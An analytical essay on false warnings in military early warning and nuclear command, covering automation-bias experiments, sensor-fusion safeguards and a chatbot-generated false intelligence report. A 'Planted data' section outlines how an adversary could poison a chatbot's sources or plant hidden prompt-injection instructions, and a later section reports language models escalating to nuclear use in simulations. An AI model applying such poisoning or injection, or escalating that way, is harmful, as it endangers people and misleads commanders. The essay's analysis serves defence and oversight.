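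On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. Janes reported that the shootdowns happened while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, so an unidentified aircraft was much more likely than usual to be hostile. Suspicion first fell on a Patriot battery, but ThePrint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the missiles. If so, the most expensive of these mistakes did not depend on an automated ground system. Taking decisions away from the computer would not prevent a pilot from making a similar mistake during a real attack.

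### Birds over Poland and Lithuania

Birds can also set off an air-defence response. On 6 September 2026 Poland sent up helicopters and suspended operations at Rzeszów airport, a hub for Western aid to Ukraine, because of birds. On 13 September birds caused a 38-minute alert in Lithuania, and the authorities closed Vilnius airport and scrambled a NATO jet.

A flock can look like a drone because a radar cannot separate objects that are close together. Its beam spreads with distance, so a beam one degree wide is almost 900 metres across at a range of 50 km. If the whole flock is inside the beam at about the same distance from the radar, the echoes merge into one and their energy adds up. If one large bird reflects as much energy as a surface of 0.01 square metres, ten together reflect, on average, about as much as 0.1 square metres, which is plausible for a small drone made of plastic or foam.

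Migrating birds can also move like drones, holding a steady course at low altitude for hours as a drone on autopilot does. Large birds commonly fly at 50 to 80 km/h, and a strong tailwind can push their ground speed past 100 km/h. A Shahed attack drone is much faster, at roughly 180 km/h, but many smaller drones fly at about the same speed as the birds. Both alarms came in September, when large numbers of birds migrate.

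Radar engineers have long kept birds off the screen by filtering out small, slow objects. To detect drones, a defender has to let some of those objects back in, including birds. Setting the threshold for missile detection involves the same trade-off. A radar that measures fine changes in frequency can look for the slow rhythm of wingbeats or the much faster one of a propeller. But the birds in a flock flap out of step, which blurs the pattern, so someone may have to check by sight.

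The authorities had good reason to accept some false alarms. About twenty Russian drones had flown into Poland in September 2025, so the chance that an unknown object was a drone was no longer negligible. Closing an airport for less than an hour does far less harm than an airliner hitting a drone would. Ukraine fires at probable decoys for the same reason.

Tomasz Drewniak, a retired Polish air force general, argues that Russia could exploit the confusion with objects built to look like drones. This seems broadly right, because even a flock of birds can trigger a response before anyone identifies it, so the objects would not have to withstand close inspection. Balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes from Belarus closed Vilnius airport several times in October 2025, which shows that even crude objects can disrupt a capital city. Russia could use such objects to probe, exhaust or desensitise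 NATO's air defences.

Russia would also risk being caught, because a fake drone, unlike a bird, leaves wreckage with Russian parts in it. If NATO found the wreckage, it would have proof of a deliberate violation. Russia could try to claim that the objects were stray decoys from the war in Ukraine, but that explanation would become less believable after a few incidents.

The birds caused alarms about drones, not nuclear missiles, and no deception was involved. A flock shares a drone's apparent size, height and approximate speed, but nothing in nature flies like a ballistic missile for several minutes. When the moon set off the Thule radar in 1960, its slow passage between the two beams showed that it was not a missile. The bird alarms therefore support the idea that a state could cheaply provoke an air-defence alert, but they give little reason to think it could fake a missile attack.

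### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a mistake that originated in a written intelligence report rather than a sensor. The report, which circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, identified the ship, then in the Middle East, as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

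The report began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst asked an AI chatbot about it. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo.

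The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because readers might have known to be careful with a chatbot's answer. Commanders instead received a document "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They treated it as accurate and began to plan an operation.

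The later steps rest on different numbers of anonymous sources, which Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* set out in its summary of CNN's story:

| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two |
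| The intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors had happened before in the intelligence community | One |

Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. It is unclear why they looked again. If a second review is routine before any boarding, the system worked, though late, but if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

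CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* noted that the ship's destination was also unknown. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to verifying intelligence rigorously.

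Many outlets have repeated the account, but they all rely on CNN's sources, so their repetition doesn't make it more credible. Four people describing the same operation is reasonable evidence that it happened. The claim that it almost started a war is weaker. Boarding a Chinese merchant ship would very probably have caused a serious diplomatic dispute and could have led to an exchange of fire, but both governments would have had many chances to stop before a war. Still, the aircraft and boarding teams were real, so the incident went further than most of the invented scenarios about AI and escalation.

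China reacted through its state media. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who warned that AI becomes risky when speed takes priority over verification. American sources made a similar criticism to CNN, describing a decentralised push to adopt AI in which different parts of the government use different tools, with no common standard for checking the output.

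This incident shows that a false statement about a nuclear threat can pass from an AI system through an analyst to commanders, and get aircraft into the air before anyone traces its source. It differs from a spoofed early warning in almost every technical respect. Nobody sent a counterfeit signal, no sensor gave a false reading, and as far as anyone knows, no adversary contributed to the chatbot's mistake. The forces were preparing a boarding rather than a nuclear strike, and they had much longer than half an hour.

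### Planted data

An adversary could have tried to produce the same false report on purpose through data poisoning, by planting false information in the chatbot's public sources, which are open to almost anyone. A false cargo listing, a fake company website or an invented news story could have linked the ship to a nuclear programme. Someone has already inserted false positions for nearly 100 warships into public ship-tracking data.

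The secret part is better protected, but an adversary could corrupt it without breaking into an American archive. People who know or suspect that the United States is listening can transmit a false message for it to intercept. One deceiver could plant the same claim in a public document and an intercepted message, much as a deceiver might fool both a satellite and a radar. A chatbot that found the claim in both places would seem to have two independent sources.

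Software may be especially poor at judging whether sources are independent when many outlets repeat the same claim. A program that counted outlets would treat the many retellings of CNN's story as confirmation. An adversary could easily create the same pattern by copying one false story to many websites. A planted page can also contain hidden instructions to the chatbot (prompt injection), which could affect its answer even if nobody believed the page.

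Deliberate deception would have an advantage over random error because a deceiver can choose the subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts ask chatbots 100,000 questions a month and get a false answer to one in 1,000. Nearly all of those 100 false answers will concern matters too minor for anyone to move an aircraft. A deceiver would wait for a crisis and plant a false claim about something commanders can't ignore. The number of questions is also likely to grow. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all levels of classification, according to the Hindustan Times.

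Planted data might also pass the check that stopped the boarding. Officials found the error when they traced the claim to a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. If the claim had come from planted documents, they would have traced it to what looked like real evidence. Showing that the documents were false would have taken longer and might have required a source inside the shipping company or an inspection of the cargo.

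A deceiver would face serious obstacles, however. It would not know which tool an analyst was using, which websites the tool searched or how the tool weighed them against secret intelligence, and it could not make the analyst ask about that ship. Most planted items would probably go unread, and any that an analyst recognised as false would warn the Americans that somebody was trying to cause an incident. No public case shows planted data getting as far through the system as the chatbot's error did.

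Evidence from elsewhere in the war with Iran suggests that a wrong entry in a military database can be fatal. More than 150 people died when an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school. Military Times reported, citing sources briefed on preliminary findings, that US Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that critics first suspected AI, but people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. Nobody is known to have planted false data. If the preliminary findings are right, a false entry led to the strike because nobody corrected it in time, and the same entry planted by an intruder would have had the same consequences.

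Planted data could therefore plausibly have sent aircraft towards the ship. It could not have made a missile appear on a warning display, because a text report creates no radar or infrared track. In early warning, planted data could only make a track from another source seem more credible, as alarming intelligence did under NORAD's old rule.

The officials who called off the boarding had at least the time it takes to plan an operation and get aircraft airborne. A missile-warning crew has three minutes, which is too short to investigate where an intelligence report came from. So analysts would have to expose a planted report before the alarm, when it might be one routine item among thousands.

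## Experiments on how people respond to machine warnings

Experiments can measure how often people accept a machine's false output, because the researcher decides when the machine is wrong and can count how many people follow it. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship all accepted false outputs, but incidents like these can't show how often that happens, because people rarely record the false outputs they catch.

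### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

The largest such experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by a few features of the airframe. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its suggestion was right.

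Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with participants' knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn used a statistical model to estimate it at 20% for those with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Describing the AI as fully tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

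A changed answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias, since some of the advice was correct. Participants also did little better than chance in the practice rounds, getting 53% right on average when guessing would have got 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, so the study is better evidence of people's willingness to take advice than of their failure to check it.

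A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), came closer to measuring that failure. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

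| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15.0% to 21.3% | 4.4% to 12.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as matched members of the public, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military training is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it. The public took the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

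Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The apparent automation bias in this experiment may therefore be deference to any adviser. If so, a warning crew might accept a planted intelligence report from a colleague about as readily as a false classification from software.

### Ignoring a true alarm

People can also reject a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it.

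They report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably does not measure rejection. The cadets had an AI adviser in about 520 of these rounds, and the analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been during practice, the AI would have agreed with their first answer in about three-quarters of the rounds in which it was right.

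Repeated false alarms can lead to the same error by wearing down people's attention. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Their monitors sound so often that nurses may stop reacting to them. A missile-warning crew could easily develop the same habit. With 1,200 false tracks for every real one, an operator who dismissed every track without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would miss every launch.

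Research suggests that a machine's past performance can lead people to trust it too little or too much. Horowitz and Kahn cite a finding that people trust a system less after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A filter that removed most false tracks could therefore make crews less likely to question the remaining tracks, even as it reduced fatigue.

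The aircraft experiments could not have produced alarm fatigue. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and participants received feedback only during practice, so they had little chance to learn that the adviser was often wrong. A proper test would need long shifts, hundreds of false alarms that participants later learned were false, and a rare real one. No published experiment appears to have done this with missile-warning crews. Airline pilots worry about desensitisation, but their worries cannot be used to estimate an error rate. The Space Force could estimate the rate from its records, because its satellites detect several real launches a month.

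### Playing the president

If crews don't catch a false warning, the president has to decide whether to act on it. Researchers Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation of that decision. The simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, is named after the card that carries the president's identification codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they tested it on Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

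ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* reproduces an account by a Guardian reporter who tried the simulation. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, and that analysts had high confidence they were heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide beside him stayed silent. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, he had 15 minutes to choose a response, and the retaliatory strikes he could order would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

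Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons even when someone cautioned them about uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Worryingly, this suggests that doubt about a warning may not be enough to stop a launch. But measuring the caution's effect would require a comparison with players who received the same warning without it.

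The players also knew that nobody would die, and a simulation about launching missiles may itself encourage players to launch them. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the director of the campaign group, which was one of the sponsors, called for an end to launch on warning. This is not evidence that the results are biased. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the players' actions and interviews for release that December, so outsiders can check for bias.

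Part of the tendency to launch may come from how the options are presented. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner gave some people a list of strikes and others the same list with "don't launch" added. More people declined to launch when the list included that choice, and the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Without the option listed, such people apparently wanted to refuse but did not think of it or did not realise they could.

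*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested a related effect on 2,957 Americans. They read about a costly ground war with Iran and chose between continuing it and ending it with a nuclear strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in the other. Later, everyone saw both strikes alongside the ground war. Support for the smaller strike rose once people could compare it with the larger one, including among some who had previously rejected any nuclear attack. The study is evidence about how advisers brief a president, not about whether people believe an alarm, since participants never had to judge if a warning was true.

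### Why a state might remove the human check

These simulations keep a person between the warning and the weapons, but a state might make its nuclear threats more credible by removing that person. Suppose a country threatens a nuclear attack if its opponent crosses some line. If the opponent can retaliate in kind, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the opponent may assume that no leader would do it. A computer would not take the consequences into account unless someone had programmed it to. By handing over the decision, a leader gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

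Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers.

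| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12 points | Up | No significant change, about 39% either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

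The public found the automated threat more credible. The MPs did not, but they were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought an automated threat would be an easier excuse for backing down. In their article about the study, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the effects "meaningful but modest". In the 2023 survey, more than 40% of the public supported defying the threat in either version.

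The human check that could stop a false warning also makes the threat hard to believe. A state that removes the check to gain leverage becomes more vulnerable to deception. The trigger in this scenario would be especially easy to exploit, because strike aircraft can set it off and false aircraft are much easier to create on a radar than false missiles. If the threat were public, a third party would also know exactly which event to fake.

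A rough calculation suggests that automating the threat is not worth the risk. It assumes that automation makes the opponent nine percentage points more likely to back down, which is generous because the MPs were giving opinions, not making a government's decision. Automation is then worthwhile only if 0.09 × G is greater than f × L, where G is what the threatening state gains if its opponent backs down, L is what it loses in a nuclear war, and f is the chance that a false warning triggers a launch during the crisis. If the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, f has to be below about 1 in 11,000. American sensors produced up to two corroborated false alarms a year between 1977 and 1983, and the upper rate implies a chance of roughly 1 in 13 during a two-week crisis. A modern system could be much more reliable and still carry a risk far above 1 in 11,000. The calculation also leaves out the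 danger that the opponent crosses the line despite the threat.

A state would do better to bluff, by announcing an automated system while secretly keeping a person in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this, and point out that an opponent could hardly verify the claim because no state would share the source code. They avoided the problem in their experiment by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis the opponent might suspect a bluff, and the threatening state might then feel pressure to demonstrate the system, which would mean building one. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to go that far. I think the incentive to build one is weak, and strongest for a leader who is losing a war and has little left to protect.

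The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, the one known precedent, was more cautious. It checked for radiation, shock waves and changes in air pressure from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A false radar track could not have met those conditions, and the officer still had to give the order.

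### Language models in the leader's chair

In a widely reported simulation, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) presents this as a way to observe AI decisions directly, whereas earlier surveys had tested only what people think of AI. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that 95% of games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Skyresearch's *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* reports that there were only 21 games, so those percentages represent 20 and 16 games.

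We can infer little from the simulation about how an officer would read a sensor, because the models had a different task. On each turn, a model received a description of the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move and chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to nuclear war. An officer has to judge whether a detection is real. How readily a model escalates may not indicate how well it would recognise a faulty satellite.

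In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) contrast the models with Stanislav Petrov, who they say observed the taboo against using nuclear weapons. But Petrov was deciding whether to believe a satellite warning, and he had no weapons to launch. The simulation would be more relevant to a government that let a model choose its response, but AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would accept such an arrangement.

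### Who can stand in for a warning crew

The cadets, who had some military training, were far better at identifying aircraft than the general public and much less likely to follow bad advice, so error rates from the public should not be applied to crews. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect trained people to do it differently, but the cadets' results count against that.

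Cadets are better stand-ins, but still imperfect. They took a short survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and they had not spent months watching a real warning system. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend testing non-commissioned officers and mid-career personnel. They also cite a 2025 conjoint experiment by Paul Lushenko with members of the US military. Participants in a conjoint experiment compare hypothetical options, so it measures what they say they would trust rather than what they do when a machine is wrong.

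The aircraft task also differs from missile warning in two ways that a better sample would not fix. The AI adviser was right only about half the time, while a warning filter may be right for months on end. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people would check such a filter less, which could make real crews more likely to accept a false track. Participants also worked alone, while a real crew can telephone another command post and compare its data, as officers did in 1979 and 1980. This should make crews less likely to accept a false track.

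Students and politicians are more reasonable substitutes for a president than for a crew, because a president would also be facing the decision for the first time. Even so, the MPs' answers about credibility differed from the public's. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame on cyber operations and nuclear weapons with 580 players. The players chose a country's strategy, which is a leader's job, so the large sample does not make the game a test of how a crew would respond.

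Training could also make real crews worse than any of these groups at rejecting a machine's mistakes. The West Point cadets did this well, and the academy teaches them how AI can fail. The Army, however, had trained its Patriot crews to trust the system.

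## Safeguards in system design and doctrine

Training a crew to question a warning helps only if the crew has something to check it against. In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers recognized warnings as false within minutes because they could compare the display with what the satellites and radars were detecting. Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, requires that comparison before an attack is confirmed.

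### Two sensors or one verdict

Requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack guards against a fault or deception that affects only one. Sunlit cloud can dazzle an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a missile's echo on radar. Waiting for radar confirmation takes time, because the long-range American radars cannot detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch. A government that fears losing its weapons before then has a reason to object to the requirement.

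The rule also requires someone to know which sensor supplied which evidence, and sensor fusion can hide this. Suppose a crisis has raised the prior odds of an attack to one in a thousand, and software multiplies the likelihood ratios from a satellite and a radar to produce a single probability. The table uses invented figures and counts a sensor as confirming an attack only if its own likelihood ratio is at least 900 to 1.

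| Satellite evidence | Radar evidence | Fused probability of attack | Sensors that confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 to 1 for an attack | 990 to 1 for an attack | 99.9% | Both |
| 1,000,000 to 1 for an attack | 100 to 1 against | 91% | Satellite only |
| 100 to 1 for an attack | 100 to 1 for an attack | 91% | Neither |

When the satellite's evidence is very strong, the software reports a 91% chance of attack even if the radar detects nothing. A deceiver could produce that result by fooling the satellite alone, whereas the two-sensor rule would leave the warning unconfirmed. The software also reports 91% when both sensors detect faint signals. Fusion is useful in that case, because a real attack might look like that and neither sensor would have confirmed it. An officer who receives only the number cannot tell which case produced it.

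Machine learning could weaken the rule in a less noticeable way. In records of genuine launches, the satellite and the radar nearly always agree, so a model can score well by relying on whichever sensor is easier to interpret. Its designers might believe it needs both sensors when an attacker has to fool only one. They could check for this by testing the model with a false signal in one sensor and nothing in the other.

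### What Chinese researchers write about false alarms

China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could apply a two-sensor rule. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), Richter and Tom of the University of California, Berkeley, conclude from Chinese military and technical writing that China probably lacks this safeguard.

Much of their evidence concerns speed. Chinese strategy texts treat a fast response as a way for a small nuclear force to survive a first strike. The 2020 edition of a leading military textbook calls for land-based missiles on high alert and barely mentions false alarms. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, while American military analysts worried more about false positives. More recently, a research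 director in China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

Researchers linked to a missile test site at Korla, in western China, have tried to speed up the recognition of ballistic missiles by fusing data from many sensors. Others have used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into a single output. Richter and Tom argue that operators with minutes to decide may rely on a single high-confidence assessment based on fused data instead of waiting for two separate assessments.

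Chinese researchers take false alarms seriously as an engineering problem. A group at the Air Force Early Warning Academy has studied their causes in infrared satellites. Another team proposed combining several scans and counting only detections that appear where a real object should be next. Random noise rarely passes that test, but a smoothly moving false target created by a repeater would. There has also been some political discussion. In 2021, an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

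The conclusion about China's actual procedures is plausible but weakly supported, because engineers write mainly about technical design and a government would probably keep its rules for confirming an attack secret. Richter and Tom acknowledge that these procedures are difficult to judge with high confidence, and that a country can fuse its data and still have a two-sensor rule. They would change their assessment if they saw evidence that fused output was only advisory, that each sensor's data was assessed separately, or that Chinese leaders were discussing the risk of false alarms more openly.

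### The case for fusion, and separate verdicts

Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT who worked on strategic stability for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, sees less danger in fusion. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he writes that software already does much of the processing of American infrared and radar data. AI could compare new detections with records of past launches and assess them faster. He accepts that AI might cause a false alarm but considers the risk "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. Some Chinese analysts similarly expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

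Long is right to compare AI with the present system rather than a perfect one. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep working if a sensor fails. But he gives no error rates, and his argument is stronger for accidents than for deception. He also suggests adding intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols. Alarming intelligence, planted or not, could then make up for a missing radar track, as it could under NORAD's old rule.

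A warning system could keep most of the benefits by assessing each sensor's data separately, which Richter and Tom call "dual algorithms". One model would receive only infrared data and another only radar data, and each would produce its result before receiving the other's. A fused assessment could also be provided as advice. The separate results would expose a deception that affected only one sensor, even if the fused score was high.

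Requiring two sensors to agree makes it more likely that a real attack will go unconfirmed. If each sensor detects 99% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect about 98%. Separate software also does not guarantee independent errors. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that developers have to train models partly on simulations built from intelligence about foreign missiles, because enemy launches are rare. If that intelligence is wrong, both models may make the same mistake. Using different developers would help only if they did not train their models on the same simulated missiles.

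Neither version of the rule works well for bombers and cruise missiles, which give off much less heat than a rocket, so a satellite may be unable to confirm a radar detection. The safeguard is therefore weakest against false aircraft, which are easier to create than false missiles. The danger is smaller if a country uses radar tracks of aircraft and cruise missiles only for air defence, and Richter and Tom think air defence is the main reason for China's interest in detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft.

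### Raw data and stated confidence

Falcone and colleagues begin their article with a fictional sergeant at an American warning base in 2028. He used to check every alarm against the sensor's settings and raw output, but the new machine-learning software doesn't display them. When the software reports a missile, he has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and cannot tell whether the software is wrong.

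Access to raw sensor data helps crews catch errors introduced after the sensor, whether by a faulty classifier or an intruder. The best evidence for this safeguard is the false alarm of November 1979, which officers with direct sensor data doubted in less than a minute. It helps much less against spoofing, because a counterfeit echo is already in the raw data. The data must also reach the crew by a route that bypasses the fusion computer, or an intruder could falsify both the raw data and the computer's output.

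However, people cannot inspect everything. According to Long, American analysts now receive so many satellite images that they need machine learning to sort them. A practical compromise would be to show crews the direct data only for tracks about to trigger a high-confidence report. Even that would require time, skilled operators and regular practice.

An operator looking at a radar return can see whether it is faint or clear, but an algorithm may report only "attack" or "no attack". Falcone and colleagues argue that because the answer is nearly always a correct "no attack", operators may come to think the software is more accurate than it is. Reporting a confidence level with each answer would remind them that it could be wrong, provided the level is calibrated, meaning that judgments the software rates as 99% likely to be true are true 99% of the time.

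Well-calibrated software should be wrong about once in every 100 cases in which it is 99% sure of a missile. At five or six real missile events a month, collecting 100 such cases would take about 18 months, and checking a claim of 99.9% would take 15 years. The test would measure only how well the software recognises missiles, since a test launch and an attack may look the same at first. The probability of an attack cannot be calibrated this way because there is no set of real nuclear attacks to use. High confidence also does not rule out deception, because an adversarial example can raise the stated confidence as well as change the label.

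Deliberate tests could fill some of these gaps. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes simulated attacks on both the software and its operators, including operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. These would test for automation bias as well as technical weaknesses, and show whether defences such as adversarial training work against an attacker who adapts. The tests would need classified data and outside experts cleared to see it. The results would also have to lead to changes in how crews work, which did not happen after Patriot's tests before 2003.

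### Using AI to argue that an alarm is false

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposed an algorithm that would look for evidence that no attack is under way. Sankaran argued that warning systems already process data quickly but leave the leader little to do except endorse the sensor reports. His algorithm would learn from past false alarms and examine each new alarm in several ways, including some that don't rely on sensor data.

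Sankaran models this on human judgement. He cites Stanislav Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who saw signs in 1983 that Soviet forces were going on unusual alert during a NATO nuclear exercise and decided not to raise American readiness. A later official review called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots was interpreting Soviet military activity, not a missile warning, but both men considered an innocent explanation when the obvious reaction was to prepare for war.

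The lack of suitable training data is a serious obstacle. Only a handful of false attack warnings are well documented, and their causes are very different. A model that had learned to recognise false warnings caused by the moon and a faulty chip might be no better at recognising a spoofed radar track. Crews have recorded far more routine false tracks, but a model trained on them would mostly learn about fires, clouds and sensor noise.

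An algorithm designed to find reasons to doubt an alarm would also affect a decision when it found none. Suppose it flags 90% of false warnings and 5% of real ones, and that the odds of a real attack are 89 to 1, as in the earlier crisis example. A flag would reduce the odds to about 5 to 1, and the absence of a flag would raise them to about 850 to 1. A leader who required odds of 100 to 1 before launching would have waited without the algorithm but would launch if it raised no flag. The increase is justified only if the algorithm detects deception as well as it detects accidental false warnings. A deceiver who had studied the algorithm could design a false warning that it would not flag.

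An enemy could also misuse the algorithm by making a real attack resemble an old false alarm. The algorithm would therefore be safer if it gave people specific, checkable reasons to doubt a warning, such as a missing radar track, rather than a second probability. These reasons would be most useful to a president who had time to investigate them.

### A strike that the president can cancel

Falcone and colleagues want to give the president time to decide. They call the current American option of launching on warning "launch under attack" and propose replacing it with "decide under attack". Retired admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, originated the idea.

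After receiving a warning, the president could order some or all nuclear forces to prepare a delayed strike. Bombers might stay on the ground at first to avoid alarming the other side. Crews would look for further evidence, such as detections by more sensors or the explosion of the first warheads. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real, the forces could carry out the order even if the president had died or lost contact with them.

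This addresses the fear that a president who waits will lose the ability to retaliate. It could also discourage an enemy from combining a real strike with a cyberattack meant to confuse Washington, because confusion would no longer prevent a response. Falcone and colleagues think that other major nuclear powers are more likely to hide real missiles than to fake them, and that fake attacks are more likely to come from terrorists or weaker states.

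If the proposal lets an order proceed when no further message arrives, a deceiver could fake an attack, wait for the order and then block its cancellation. If the order needs a further message to proceed, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the president's communications. Falcone and colleagues accept that the proposal would be vulnerable to a convincing false signal across several systems followed by disrupted communications. But they argue that a false attack would leave other means of communication undamaged, so a cancellation could still get through.

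That is a good answer for accidents, but a less certain one for a deceiver with access to military networks. Presidents may also find it easier to give an order they can cancel. If they were five times as likely to give one on a false warning, the proposal would reduce the risk of a mistaken strike only if fewer than one in five cancellations failed. Nobody has published a test of how presidents would behave or how reliably cancellations would arrive. A version without the automatic delayed strike would avoid this danger but lose the assurance that makes the proposal attractive.

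### Commitments to human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Governments have since made several similar commitments, but their wording differs in ways that matter for false warnings.

| Commitment | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Non-binding affirmation |
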